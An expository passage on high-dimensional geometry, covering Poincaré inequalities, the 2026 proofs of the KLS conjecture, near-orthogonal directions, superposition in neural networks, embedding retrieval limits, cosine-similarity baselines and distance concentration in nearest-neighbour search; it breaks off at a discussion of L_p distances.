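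If a vector has independent coordinates, its Poincaré constant is the largest of the coordinates' constants, whatever n is, so it can be found from one-dimensional calculations. The standard Gaussian has C_P = 1 and the unit cube has C_P = 1/π², or about 0.1, in every dimension.

Independent coordinates are not enough to make a distribution concentrate as sharply as the sphere does, and the corners of the cube are a counterexample. Let each coordinate be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let n = 1000, and let A be the corners with at most 500 ones. The number of ones has standard deviation 15.8, so about one corner in a thousand has more than 549. Changing 49 coordinates of a corner moves it a distance of √49 = 7, so A must expand by 7 to reach all but about a thousandth of the corners. For n = 1,000,000 the distance is 39. The distance grows in proportion to n^(1/4), more slowly than the typical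 length of a corner, so the corners do concentrate, but less sharply than the solid cube.

The difference comes from the Poincaré inequality. When a coordinate takes two values with equal probability, a smooth function can equal 0 near one value and 1 near the other, with slope zero at both. Its variance is ¼ and its average squared slope is 0, so no finite C_P exists. Gozlan, Roberto and Samson (2013), in *From dimension free concentration to the Poincaré inequality*, proved an equivalence for n independent copies of a distribution. There is a fixed distance ε such that the points within ε of any set of probability one half have total probability above one half, by a margin that holds for all n, if and only if the distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality. *A characterization of dimension free concentration in terms of transportation inequalities* (2008) had already established an equivalence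 of this kind for exponential bounds.

### Log-concave distributions and the KLS conjecture

Many distributions have dependent coordinates, so the rule about the worst coordinate doesn't apply to them. One large class that allows dependence is the log-concave distributions, whose densities have the form e^(−V) with V a convex function. The logarithm of such a density is concave, meaning its graph never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points. Gaussian and exponential distributions are log-concave, and so is the uniform distribution on any convex body.

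In 1995 Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits (KLS) were studying the random walks that computers use to estimate the volumes of convex bodies and draw samples from them. A random walk explores a body slowly if the body has a narrow neck, as a dumbbell does. Convex bodies have no such neck. KLS conjectured more precisely that, among all ways of cutting a convex body in two, some flat cut has the smallest dividing surface for the volume it separates, up to a factor that is the same in every dimension.

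Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, list two equivalent statements for isotropic distributions, which have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction:

- Every 1-Lipschitz function with mean zero exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−ct), where c is the same for every dimension and every body.
- The Poincaré constant C_P is below a number that is the same for every dimension and every body.

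The conjecture replaces an older bound by Payne and Weinberger, who showed that C_P is at most the squared diameter divided by π². An isotropic cube has side √12, so in 1000 dimensions its squared diameter is 12,000 and their bound is about 1216. The true value is 12/π², or about 1.2, because the coordinates are independent. The corners make the diameter large, but almost none of the volume is near them.

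The original paper proved a bound on C_P proportional to n. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, trace the later progress. Much of it relied on stochastic localization, a method due to Ronen Eldan that changes the distribution gradually and at random into one that is easier to control. Yin Tat Lee and Santosh Vempala reduced the bound to order √n, Yuansi Chen in 2021 to something smaller than any power of n, and Klartag in 2023 to order log n. In July 2026, Letwin (2026), in *The KLS Constant is O(log^{1/4} n)*, reached order √(log n). (The constant in the title is of the order of the square root of C_P.)

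### The proofs of October 2026

The last dependence on n disappeared within a few days. On 1 October 2026, Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang posted the first version of *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*, which bounded C_P by a constant times 16^(log* n). Here log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. It is 3 for n = 1000 and only 4 for a number with a million digits, but it grows without limit. The second version, dated 4 October, removed the factor 16^(log* n).

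Bizeul and colleagues also removed it, starting from a criterion of Song and Zhang. The criterion uses exponential tilts, which multiply the density by e^⟨z, x⟩ and rescale it, shifting probability in the direction z. Let F(z) be the average of a function f under the tilted distribution. The first derivative of F at z = 0 is the average of f(x) · x, and for an isotropic distribution its length is at most the root mean square of f. The criterion uses a similar bound on the higher derivatives at z = 0. If the d-th derivative, divided by d!, is at most R^d times the root mean square of f, for every f and every d, then C_P has a bound that depends only on R.

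To verify that condition, Bizeul and colleagues start with a known dimension-free bound on third moments. They use stochastic localization to extend it, by induction, to cumulants of all orders (combinations of moments that, for a Gaussian, are zero above order two). They then combine independent copies of the distribution into a log-concave distribution in more dimensions, a construction they call suspension. The cumulants of this new distribution contain the derivatives of F.

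Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan found a separate proof with an explicit constant, C_P ≤ 25, and describe the other two results as concurrent with theirs. *Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences* (2026) credits the resolution both to Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec and to Song and Zhang. Microsoft Research announced Song and Zhang's proof to the wider public on 21 October in *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (2026), written by Zhang, who works there.

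The mathematicians say that AI did much of this work. Bizeul and colleagues begin by writing that, given the progress of recent decades, the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools". They say ChatGPT found most of the proofs and ideas in their paper, though they suggested using suspension themselves. They describe their role as mostly understanding the proofs and improving the exposition. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proposed their proof's main strategy, maximising jointly over the distribution and the function f, and AI models helped turn it into an argument. Letwin reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro pointed out a special case of a key theorem and wrote the technical arguments in the appendix.

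With C_P ≤ 25, every 1-Lipschitz function of an isotropic log-concave vector has standard deviation at most 5, and it differs from its mean by 30 or more with probability below 1%. This is strong concentration in a million dimensions, where the typical length is 1000, but in 1000 dimensions the typical length is only 31.6, so the tail bound is of little use. The best universal constant is between 4, the value for the exponential distribution, and 25. Some families already had explicit constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026), which studies how steep a function must be to fit noisy data too closely, uses C_P ≤ 12 for independent log-concave coordinates and C_P ≤ 13 for balls.

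For the length of a random vector, a sharper result is available. Chen and Klartag proved that every isotropic log-concave vector X in n dimensions satisfies

Var(‖X‖²) ≤ 8n,

whereas the KLS theorem with C_P = 25 gives only 100n. Independent exponential coordinates, shifted to have mean zero, attain 8n exactly, and a Gaussian vector has 2n. Since ‖X‖ differs from √n by at most |‖X‖² − n|/√n, the root mean square of that difference is at most √8, or 2.8, in every dimension. The thin shell around the Gaussian is therefore typical of all isotropic log-concave distributions.

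### The largest variance sets the scale

Most distributions are not isotropic. Suppose a log-concave vector has covariance matrix Σ, and let σ² be its largest variance in any direction. This vector is an isotropic log-concave vector multiplied by the square root of Σ. The multiplication is a σ-Lipschitz map, so C_P is at most 25σ². C_P is also at least σ², because the coordinate in the direction of largest variance is a 1-Lipschitz function with that variance. The largest standard deviation of any 1-Lipschitz function is therefore between σ and 5σ. The dimension n affects only the typical length, which is the square root of the sum of the variances in n orthogonal directions.

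For a Gaussian distribution, the answer is exact. Prescott and colleagues show that the concentration function becomes

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ),

and that the set that grows least is a half-space whose flat edge is perpendicular to the direction of largest variance.

Suppose a Gaussian distribution in 1000 dimensions has variance 100 in one direction and variance 1 in the other 999. A half-space of measure 1% whose boundary is perpendicular to the wide direction has that boundary 23.3 from the mean. Expanding the half-space by 1 moves the boundary to 22.3, or 2.23 standard deviations, and raises the measure from 1% to 1.3%. If the variance were 1 in every direction, the same expansion would raise it to 9.2%. Reaching measure one half takes an expansion of 23.3, compared with 2.33 in the isotropic case.

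The typical length barely changes, from 31.6 to √1099, or 33.2, but its ratio to σ falls from 31.6 to 3.3, the value for an isotropic Gaussian in 11 dimensions. So a single wide direction out of a thousand is enough to make this distribution concentrate, relative to its size, like that Gaussian. A half-space of measure 1% across any of the other 999 directions still grows to 9.2%, but the concentration function is determined by the worst set. Measurements on real images therefore have to search for that set, and Prescott and colleagues search among half-spaces.

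### Distributions that do not concentrate

All the distributions in the table have 1000 dimensions and a typical length between 31 and 34. The last column gives the probability of being within distance 3 of a badly chosen set that has probability 1/2.

| Distribution | Largest standard deviation in any direction | Half, after expansion by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 1 | 99.9% |
| Solid cube with side √12 | 1 | at least 98.5% |
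| Gaussian, one direction with variance 100 | 10 | 62% |
| Two Gaussian clusters, centres 20 apart | 10 | 50% |
| Circle of radius 31.6 | 22 | 53% |
| Independent heavy-tailed coordinates | 1 | at most 79% |

**Two clusters.** An equal mixture of two isotropic Gaussians does not concentrate as the sphere does if their centres are far enough apart. Suppose each has standard deviation 1 in every direction and the centres are 20 apart. Let A be the half-space of points nearer the first centre, which has probability 1/2. Expanding A by 5 adds less than one in a million to its probability, because its edge is still 5 standard deviations short of the second centre. The gap between the clusters barely affects the distances between points, which are typically 45 within a cluster and 49 across clusters.

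The density dips between the two clusters, so the distribution is not log-concave and the KLS theorem does not apply. The largest variance is 101, and a log-concave distribution with the same covariance would have C_P of at most 2525. Here C_P is above 10²⁰. This is because a function that rises from 0 to 1 within a unit-wide strip halfway between the centres has variance ¼, but its slope is zero outside the strip, which has almost no probability. Each cluster still concentrates on its own, and expanding a set that contains half of one cluster by ε = 3 covers 99.9% of that cluster. Power describes a result by Chen, Chewi and Niles-Weed that if the components of a mixture overlap enough, and each satisfies a Poincaré inequality, then so does the mixture.

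The uniform distribution on a circle does not concentrate as the sphere does, even when the circle lies in 1000-dimensional space. Half the circle, expanded by a tenth of the radius, covers 53% of it, exactly as in two dimensions. Rotating the circle's plane can make all 1000 coordinates vary, but it changes no distances. The ambient dimension is 1000, but the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move, is 1. The covariance matrix partly reflects this, because the circle has the same total variance as a 1000-dimensional sphere of the same radius, but all of it is in two directions.

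**Heavy tails.** Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom can be rescaled to have variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but the probability that it exceeds t falls only in proportion to 1/t³. Power notes that polynomial tails like these rule out a Poincaré inequality. Suppose a point has 1000 independent coordinates with this distribution, and let A be the set of points whose largest coordinate is below its median, about 6.7. More than 1% of points have a largest coordinate of 27 or more, and A must expand by at least 20 to reach any of them. An expansion of 20, nearly two-thirds of a point's typical length, therefore leaves out over 1% of the probability, whereas for the Gaussian an expansion of 2.33 is enough to cover 99%.

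This distribution does concentrate slightly as n grows, because the typical length grows as √n and the largest coordinate only as n^(1/3). In a million dimensions, A must expand by about 209, a fifth of the typical length of 1000, to cover 99% of the probability, whereas under the Gaussian it still has to expand by only 2.33.

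## Near-orthogonality of random directions, and cosine similarity in learned representations

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the usual measure of similarity in machine learning. Search systems use it to match questions to documents, and researchers use it to compare directions inside a network. A value such as 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical value for unrelated vectors. Concentration of measure gives this baseline for random vectors, but cosines between vectors in trained models are often far from it.

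### The cosine of two random directions

Let u and v be independent random points on the unit sphere in n dimensions. Their cosine is the inner product ⟨u, v⟩. If we rotate the sphere so that u is the north pole, this cosine becomes the height of v, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.

Only one of the two vectors has to be random for this to hold. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, including one that a model has learned.

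An angle near 90° differs from 90° by about its cosine, in radians. Many language models use vectors with n = 4096, for which 1/√n is 1/64, or 0.0156. The angle between two random vectors is then 90° give or take 0.9°, compared with 90° give or take 39° in three dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84.3° and is 6.4 standard deviations from the mean. Only about one pair in 7 billion has a cosine beyond ±0.1, versus 90% of pairs in three dimensions.

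### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

At most n directions in n-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular. Many more can fit if the cosines between them only need to be close to zero, and we can estimate how many by drawing directions at random.

Draw N random unit vectors and pick a tolerance ε. By Ball's bound on caps, any one pair has a cosine beyond ±ε with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which is less than

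N² · e^(−nε²/2).

If N is at most e^(nε²/4), this bound is below 1, so some set of N vectors has every pairwise cosine within ±ε. If we draw a tenth as many vectors at random, all their pairwise cosines fall within ±ε with probability at least 99%.

| n | Standard deviation of the cosine | N for ε = 0.1 | N for ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.044 | 3 | 167 |
| 1000 | 0.032 | 12 | 22,000 |
| 4096 | 0.016 | 28,000 | 6 × 10^17 |

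The number of vectors grows exponentially in n, but the constants can keep it small. With n = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 12 vectors, far fewer than the 1000 coordinate axes, which are exactly perpendicular. The formula gives more than n vectors only when ε is above about 2√(ln n/n), which is 0.17 for n = 1000 and 0.09 for n = 4096.

Part of the shortfall comes from Ball's bound. The exact probability that a pair fails is 0.15%, so a set of about 36 random vectors in 1000 dimensions has one failing pair on average. The rest of the shortfall comes from requiring every pair to succeed. Among a million random vectors in 1000 dimensions, more than 99.8% of the pairs still have cosines within ±0.1.

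Careful placement can produce much larger sets of nearly orthogonal vectors than random draws. In 4096 dimensions, one such set consists of the 4096 coordinate unit vectors and 4096 mutually perpendicular vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/64. Suitable sign patterns exist whenever n is a power of two. The cosine between any two of these 8192 vectors is 0 or ±1/64. For random draws with ε = 1/64, the formula guarantees only one vector.

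There is also a lower bound on the largest cosine. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives Welch's bound, under which any N unit vectors in n dimensions include a pair whose cosine is at least √((N − n)/(n(N − 1))) in absolute value. For the 8192 vectors above, the bound is 0.011 and the largest cosine is 0.016. When N is much larger than n, the bound is close to 1/√n, the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors.

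### Random projection

Bounding the probability of failure for one pair and summing over all pairs also proves the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984. Suppose we project N points from a space of any dimension n onto a random k-dimensional subspace and multiply by √(n/k) to undo the average shrinkage. If k is at least a constant times ln N/δ², then with positive probability every squared distance between two points changes by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

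The proof has three steps:

1. Take the difference between two of the points and scale it to length 1. Projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random subspace is equivalent, after a rotation, to keeping the first k coordinates of a random unit vector. Their squares add up to k/n on average.
2. Bandeira and colleagues quote a tail bound for this sum. The probability that it exceeds β times its average, for β > 1, is at most exp((k/2)(1 − β + ln β)). The same expression bounds the probability that it falls below β times its average when β < 1.
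3. Adding up the probabilities for all pairs, with β = 1 + δ and β = 1 − δ, gives a total below 1 once k is at least 4 ln N/(δ − ln(1 + δ)), or roughly 8 ln N/δ².

For a million points and δ = 0.2, about 3,130 dimensions are enough to keep every distance within 11% of its original value. This number does not depend on the original dimension n, so it is the same even for points in a billion dimensions.

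As with the 12 vectors, the constants make the result useless for small sets. For 1000 points and the same δ, the formula requires about 1,560 dimensions, although any 1000 points fit exactly into 999. Projecting N perpendicular axes in this way also gives N nearly perpendicular vectors in k dimensions, which is another way to construct an exponentially large set.

### More features than dimensions

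Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks usually assume that a network represents each feature, a property of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", as a direction. If those directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, the network might store far more features than it has dimensions, which these researchers call superposition.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, gave superposition its standard form, but the idea is older. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces it to studies of word embeddings from 2016 and 2018, and to work by Olah and colleagues in 2020 that made it a hypothesis about networks in general.

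In the toy model, N features have values f₁, …, f_N, most of which are zero for any given input. The network has only n dimensions, with n < N, and stores the values as a single vector

h = f₁w₁ + … + f_N w_N,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i. Suppose that each direction has length 1. To read feature i back, take the inner product of h with wᵢ. This gives fᵢ plus the sum of fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ over all the other features, which is called interference.

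If the directions are random and k other features are active with value 1, the interference has standard deviation √(k/n). For n = 4096 and k = 40, this is about 0.1. Suppose there are a million features and the network counts a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. An inactive feature crosses that threshold only if its interference exceeds about 5 standard deviations, so on average about 0.2 of the million do so for each input. But with 1000 active features, the standard deviation rises to 0.49 and the threshold misclassifies a large share of the features, so the number of features active at once matters far more than the number stored.

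Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this task and found that they stored more features than dimensions when the features were sparse, meaning rarely active. The features were often arranged in regular shapes rather than random directions. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three features in a plane, 120° apart, so that each pair has cosine −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, a standard network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers all three values exactly. If all three features are active with the same value, the three vectors cancel and h is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this input from an empty one.

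So having many nearly perpendicular directions does not guarantee that a network can recover sums of them. The survey gives the known requirements, up to constants and logarithms. The number of dimensions n must grow almost as fast as k² for one fixed linear readout to recover every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy. A slower method that searches for the sparsest explanation of h needs only about k · log(N/k) dimensions.

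A network can store more features than it can compute with. Adler and Shavit, whose 2024 result the survey describes, considered networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute, for any chosen list of feature pairs, whether both features in each pair are active. Such networks can handle at most on the order of n²/log n outputs, whereas storage alone allows a number of features exponential in n.

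*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) connects interference to the observation that larger language models predict text better. In the paper's version of the toy model, when the network represents all the features, its error falls as 1/n for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because interference from one active feature adds a squared cosine to the error, and squared cosines average 1/n for random vectors. Even the best arrangement hardly improves on this, because Welch's limit is close to 1/√n when N is much larger than n, so its square is close to 1/n.

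They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature and its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/n, and the part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell as n^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

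*Emergent phases of superposition* cites two language-model studies from 2026 that support the same scaling. The match is suggestive, but wider models also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of width and depth. In the toy model, the exponent also changes when a few features are much more frequent than the rest. As a stronger test, Shi and colleagues suggest changing the width or the feature frequencies and checking whether interference predicts the change in error.

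### One vector per document

Embedding search provides a second test of how much fits into n dimensions. A model turns each document into a vector in advance and each query into a vector when it arrives, and the search returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query vector. If users may want any k of the N documents, the test is whether every set of k documents has a query vector that returns exactly that set.

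Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound on the dimension this takes. They require every wanted document to score higher than every unwanted one by at least 2γ, where γ is the margin. For any two different sets of k documents, one document belongs only to the first set and another only to the second. The query vectors for the two sets must rank that pair in opposite orders, each by at least 2γ, which forces the query vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Since volume scales as radius to the power n, there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^n query vectors, and so at most that many possible sets of k documents.

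The bound is only 12 dimensions for γ = 0.1, a million documents and k = 2. It rises to 425 for k = 100, and to 7,137 for 10 billion documents and k = 1000, which is more than the roughly 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in research use.

The larger figures need correcting because Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed, in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, that for a large collection the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k) in any number of dimensions. For k = 100 this is 0.05, so no embedding reaches a margin of 0.1. With γ = 0.05 the lower bound falls from 425 to 335. They also used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to prove that a dimension of order k · log(N/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of the best possible order. The dimension needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents, which helps to explain how about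 a thousand dimensions can serve billions of them.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, which has 50,000 short documents listing things that people like and 1000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with exactly two correct answers. The correct answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every pair of them. The leading embedding models of 2025, with 1024 to 4096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results.

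But 12 dimensions were enough when Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors for the 46 documents directly, without a language model, so the geometry did not cause the models' failure.

Later work found the same gap on other tests. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors of existing models fixed and searched for the best query vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, the best query vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the correct documents, but the models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than half. Extra training helped on the training questions but not on new ones. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, one model reached 98% on the questions it had trained on and 25% on the others.

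Dimension can still be the obstacle for some tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed a family of queries and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while models that store several vectors per document need only polynomial size.

### Learned vectors share a direction

The calculations for random vectors show how much room there is. They do not predict the cosines between vectors that a model has learned.

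In CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in one space, images of pure noise have a cosine of about 0.25 with a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", while photographs that match the prompt reach only about 0.3 (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). In the common 512-dimensional version of CLIP, the cosine between random vectors would have a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.044. A cosine of 0.25 would then be 5.7 standard deviations out, and the probability of one that high or higher would be below one in 100 million. Judged against random vectors, the noise would seem strongly related to cats.

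A shared direction is enough to produce such values. Suppose every vector has the form

√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · r,

where m is a unit vector common to all of them and r is a random unit vector perpendicular to m, different each time. The cosine of two such vectors is ρ plus (1 − ρ) times the cosine of their random parts. So it averages ρ, with a standard deviation of about (1 − ρ)/√n. An average cosine of 0.25 requires a component of only 0.5 along m, and three quarters of each vector's squared length can still be random. In 512 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.033, and a cosine of 0.3 would be 1.5 standard deviations above the average instead of 6.8 above zero.

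CLIP works despite its high baseline cosine because it labels an image by comparing the image's cosines with several prompts, and a constant added to all of them does not change which is highest. When only one pair is scored, the baseline can make its cosine misleading.

Averaging the vectors in a sample, after scaling each to length 1, measures their shared direction. The squared length of this average equals the average cosine over all pairs, apart from a small contribution from each vector paired with itself. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two corresponding diagnostics, the mean cosine of 10,000 random pairs and the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. If all the vectors have the same length, the mean cosine is about the square of this ratio, so a mean cosine of 0.85 goes with a ratio of about 0.92.

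In language models the shared direction is often much stronger than in CLIP. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, and newer models do the same:

- *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined the vectors inside five families of models: BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and XGLM. In every model, random pairs had a mean cosine above 0.85 in the middle layers, and in OPT and Qwen3 it reached 0.99 or more in some layers. It typically rose quickly after the input and fell sharply in the last two layers. One model, XGLM-4.5B, also had a dip to 0.57 partway through.
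- *Lost in State Space* (2026) found a mean cosine of 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a model that uses a running state in place of attention. It cites 0.99 for sentence vectors made by averaging BERT's outputs. Typical pairs are then 0.8° apart in Mamba and 8° apart in BERT.
- *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six large language models and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next.

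Subtracting the mean vector removes most of this effect. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), doing so reduced the average cosine between the centres of clusters of internal vectors from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia-160m, a small language model, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in DINOv2, a vision model.

A mean cosine near zero does not guarantee that the vectors behave like random points on the sphere. Much of the literature uses "anisotropy" for the shared direction, but the word also describes unequal variance across directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) separates the two and measures how evenly variance is spread with IsoScore, which is computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

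Unequal variance widens the spread of cosines. Suppose the vectors have mean zero and variances λ₁, …, λₙ in n perpendicular directions. The inner product of two independent vectors then has variance λ₁² + … + λₙ², and their squared lengths average λ₁ + … + λₙ. If the lengths do not vary much, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√k, where

k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

is the effective number of dimensions. When all the variances are equal, k is n. For a Gaussian in 1000 dimensions with variance 100 in one direction and 1 in the others, k is about 110, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.095 instead of 0.032.

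### A fair baseline for cosine similarity

A fair baseline comes from unrelated pairs that match the pairs of interest in model, layer and kind of input. Shuffling the pairing is a simple way to obtain them. For CLIP, this would mean scoring each photograph against captions written for other photographs and recording the average and spread of the scores.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) shows how much the choice matters. It examines how often one layer of a language model partly cancels what the previous layer added, counting a cosine below −0.1 as a cancellation. Llama's vectors have 4096 dimensions, so for random vectors −0.1 would be 6.4 standard deviations below the mean. But the layers' contributions mostly occupy 500 to 800 of those dimensions. Cosines between contributions from different tokens had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about what random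 vectors would have in 940 dimensions.

The cutoff is therefore about 3 standard deviations out. If the cosines follow a bell curve, about 1 in 600 pairs would cross it by chance, compared with 1 in 14 billion for random vectors in 4096 dimensions. Across 4096 tokens and 16 pairs of neighbouring layers, there would be about 100 false cancellations, where the random-vector calculation predicts none. Most of the cancellations in the study are stronger than the cutoff, with cosines between −0.15 and −0.25, so the finding still holds against the fairer baseline.

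*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffling to correct similarity scores between the representations of two whole models. It repeatedly shuffles how samples are paired across the models, computes the score each time, and sets a threshold near the top of the resulting range. Scores at or below the threshold become 0, a perfect score remains 1, and the rest are rescaled in between. With a threshold of 0.9, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.5.

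The baseline has to be measured separately for each model. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) notes that the cosine of unrelated texts depends on the encoder, the model that produced the vectors, and therefore compares cosines with human ratings of similarity. A cutoff of 0.8 chosen for one encoder can be far too strict or too loose for another.

Within one model, the length of a text also affects its cosines. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines studies that use rising cosines as evidence that people's writing is becoming more alike. It recommends reporting the random-pair cosine before any trend, since a baseline of 0.9 leaves almost no room for meaning to affect the cosine. It also recommends resampling the existing vectors to find out how much of the trend would result from text length alone.

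Subtracting the mean and rescaling every vector to length 1 is a common alternative to a measured baseline, but it can mislead when two groups of texts differ in how typical they are. A typical text lies close to the mean, so little of its vector remains after subtraction, and rescaling magnifies that remainder. In short stories from an earlier study by Doshi and Hauser, this procedure reversed a real difference between the groups.

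## Distance concentration and nearest-neighbour search

Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored points closest to a query point. Search engines and recommendation systems rely on it, as do classifiers that copy the label of the most similar known example. The method needs some points to be noticeably closer to the query than others, but random points in high dimensions tend to be at nearly the same distance from it.

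### The distance between two random points

For two points u and v on the unit sphere,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2⟨u, v⟩.

The cosine ⟨u, v⟩ between two random points u and v on the unit sphere in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so for large n the distance between them is usually close to √2, or 1.41. A small cosine c shortens the distance by about c/√2, so the distance has a standard deviation of about 0.71/√n, which is 0.032 for n = 500. In three dimensions, the distance averages 1.33 and has a standard deviation of 0.47.

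Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, drew 10,000 random points on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions and found that the closest pair was 1.25 apart. The points form about 50 million pairs, so the closest pair should have a cosine that a random pair exceeds about once in 50 million tries. Under a normal approximation, that cosine is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.245, which gives a distance of 1.23. The measured distance is within 2% of this estimate, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since about 19 pairs should be closer than 1.25. In three dimensions, the closest pair among the same number of points would be about 0.0003 apart.

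Adding points barely brings the nearest neighbour closer. With points drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, we would need about 4 × 10^32 of them to expect one within distance 1 of a given point.

The table gives the approximate distances from a query to the nearest and farthest of a million random points, all on the unit sphere.

| n | Nearest | Farthest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
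| 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 1000 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 1.92 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 1.77 | 1.9 |
| 768 | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.19 |
| 4096 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.08 |

Distances also concentrate away from the sphere if the coordinates are independent. The squared distance is then a sum of n independent terms. If each term has mean a and variance b, the distance is about √(na), with a standard deviation of about √(b/(4a)) whatever the dimension, as Lopez Fune (2026) derives in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. For two standard Gaussian vectors, the distance is about √(2n), or 44.7 in 1000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 1.

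### When the nearest neighbour stops being special

In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general theorem about this loss of contrast. Take N data points and a query, all independent, and let D be the distance from the query to a data point. The relative variance of D is its variance divided by its squared mean. If the relative variance tends to 0 as n grows, with N fixed, then for every ε > 0 the probability that

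farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) · nearest distance

tends to 1. Beyer and colleagues call such a query unstable, because a small error in the position of the query or the data can change which point is nearest.

The proof starts by dividing each distance by the mean distance. The result has mean 1 and a variance that tends to 0 as the dimension grows, so by Chebyshev's inequality it is eventually close to 1 with high probability. Since N is fixed, the same holds for all N of these ratios at once, and therefore for the ratio of the largest to the smallest.

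On the unit sphere, the relative variance of the distance is about 1/(4n), so the theorem applies. It would not apply if the number of points N grew exponentially with the dimension. If N = e^(n/50), the ratio of farthest to nearest distance settles near 1.22 instead of falling to 1. This N is about 5 million in 768 dimensions, an ordinary database size, but more than 10^35 in 4096 dimensions.

The theorem does not require independent coordinates, and one of its examples has correlations between all of them. Another has independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For Gaussian data, the relative variance of the distance is about 1/(2k), where k is the effective number of dimensions, which also sets the spread of cosines. In the second example, k grows without limit but very slowly, from about 34 when n = 1000 to about 126 when n is a million. The theorem gives only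 the limit, so for a real dataset the value of k matters more than the existence of the limit.

The condition fails when each point's coordinates are all equal. The points then lie on a diagonal line, so the search is one-dimensional however many coordinates there are.

Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million points and 1000 queries. When the coordinates were independent and uniform, the farthest point was around 10^7 times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only 4 times as far in 20 dimensions. In a real collection of about 13,500 images, reduced to 64 dimensions, at least half the images were within three times the distance of the nearest one for 15% of queries.

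### The choice of distance

Euclidean distance is the p = 2 case of the L_p distance, which raises the size of each coordinate difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1, the distance is the sum of the sizes of the differences. In *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) examined how p affects contrast for a query at the origin and data with independent coordinates.

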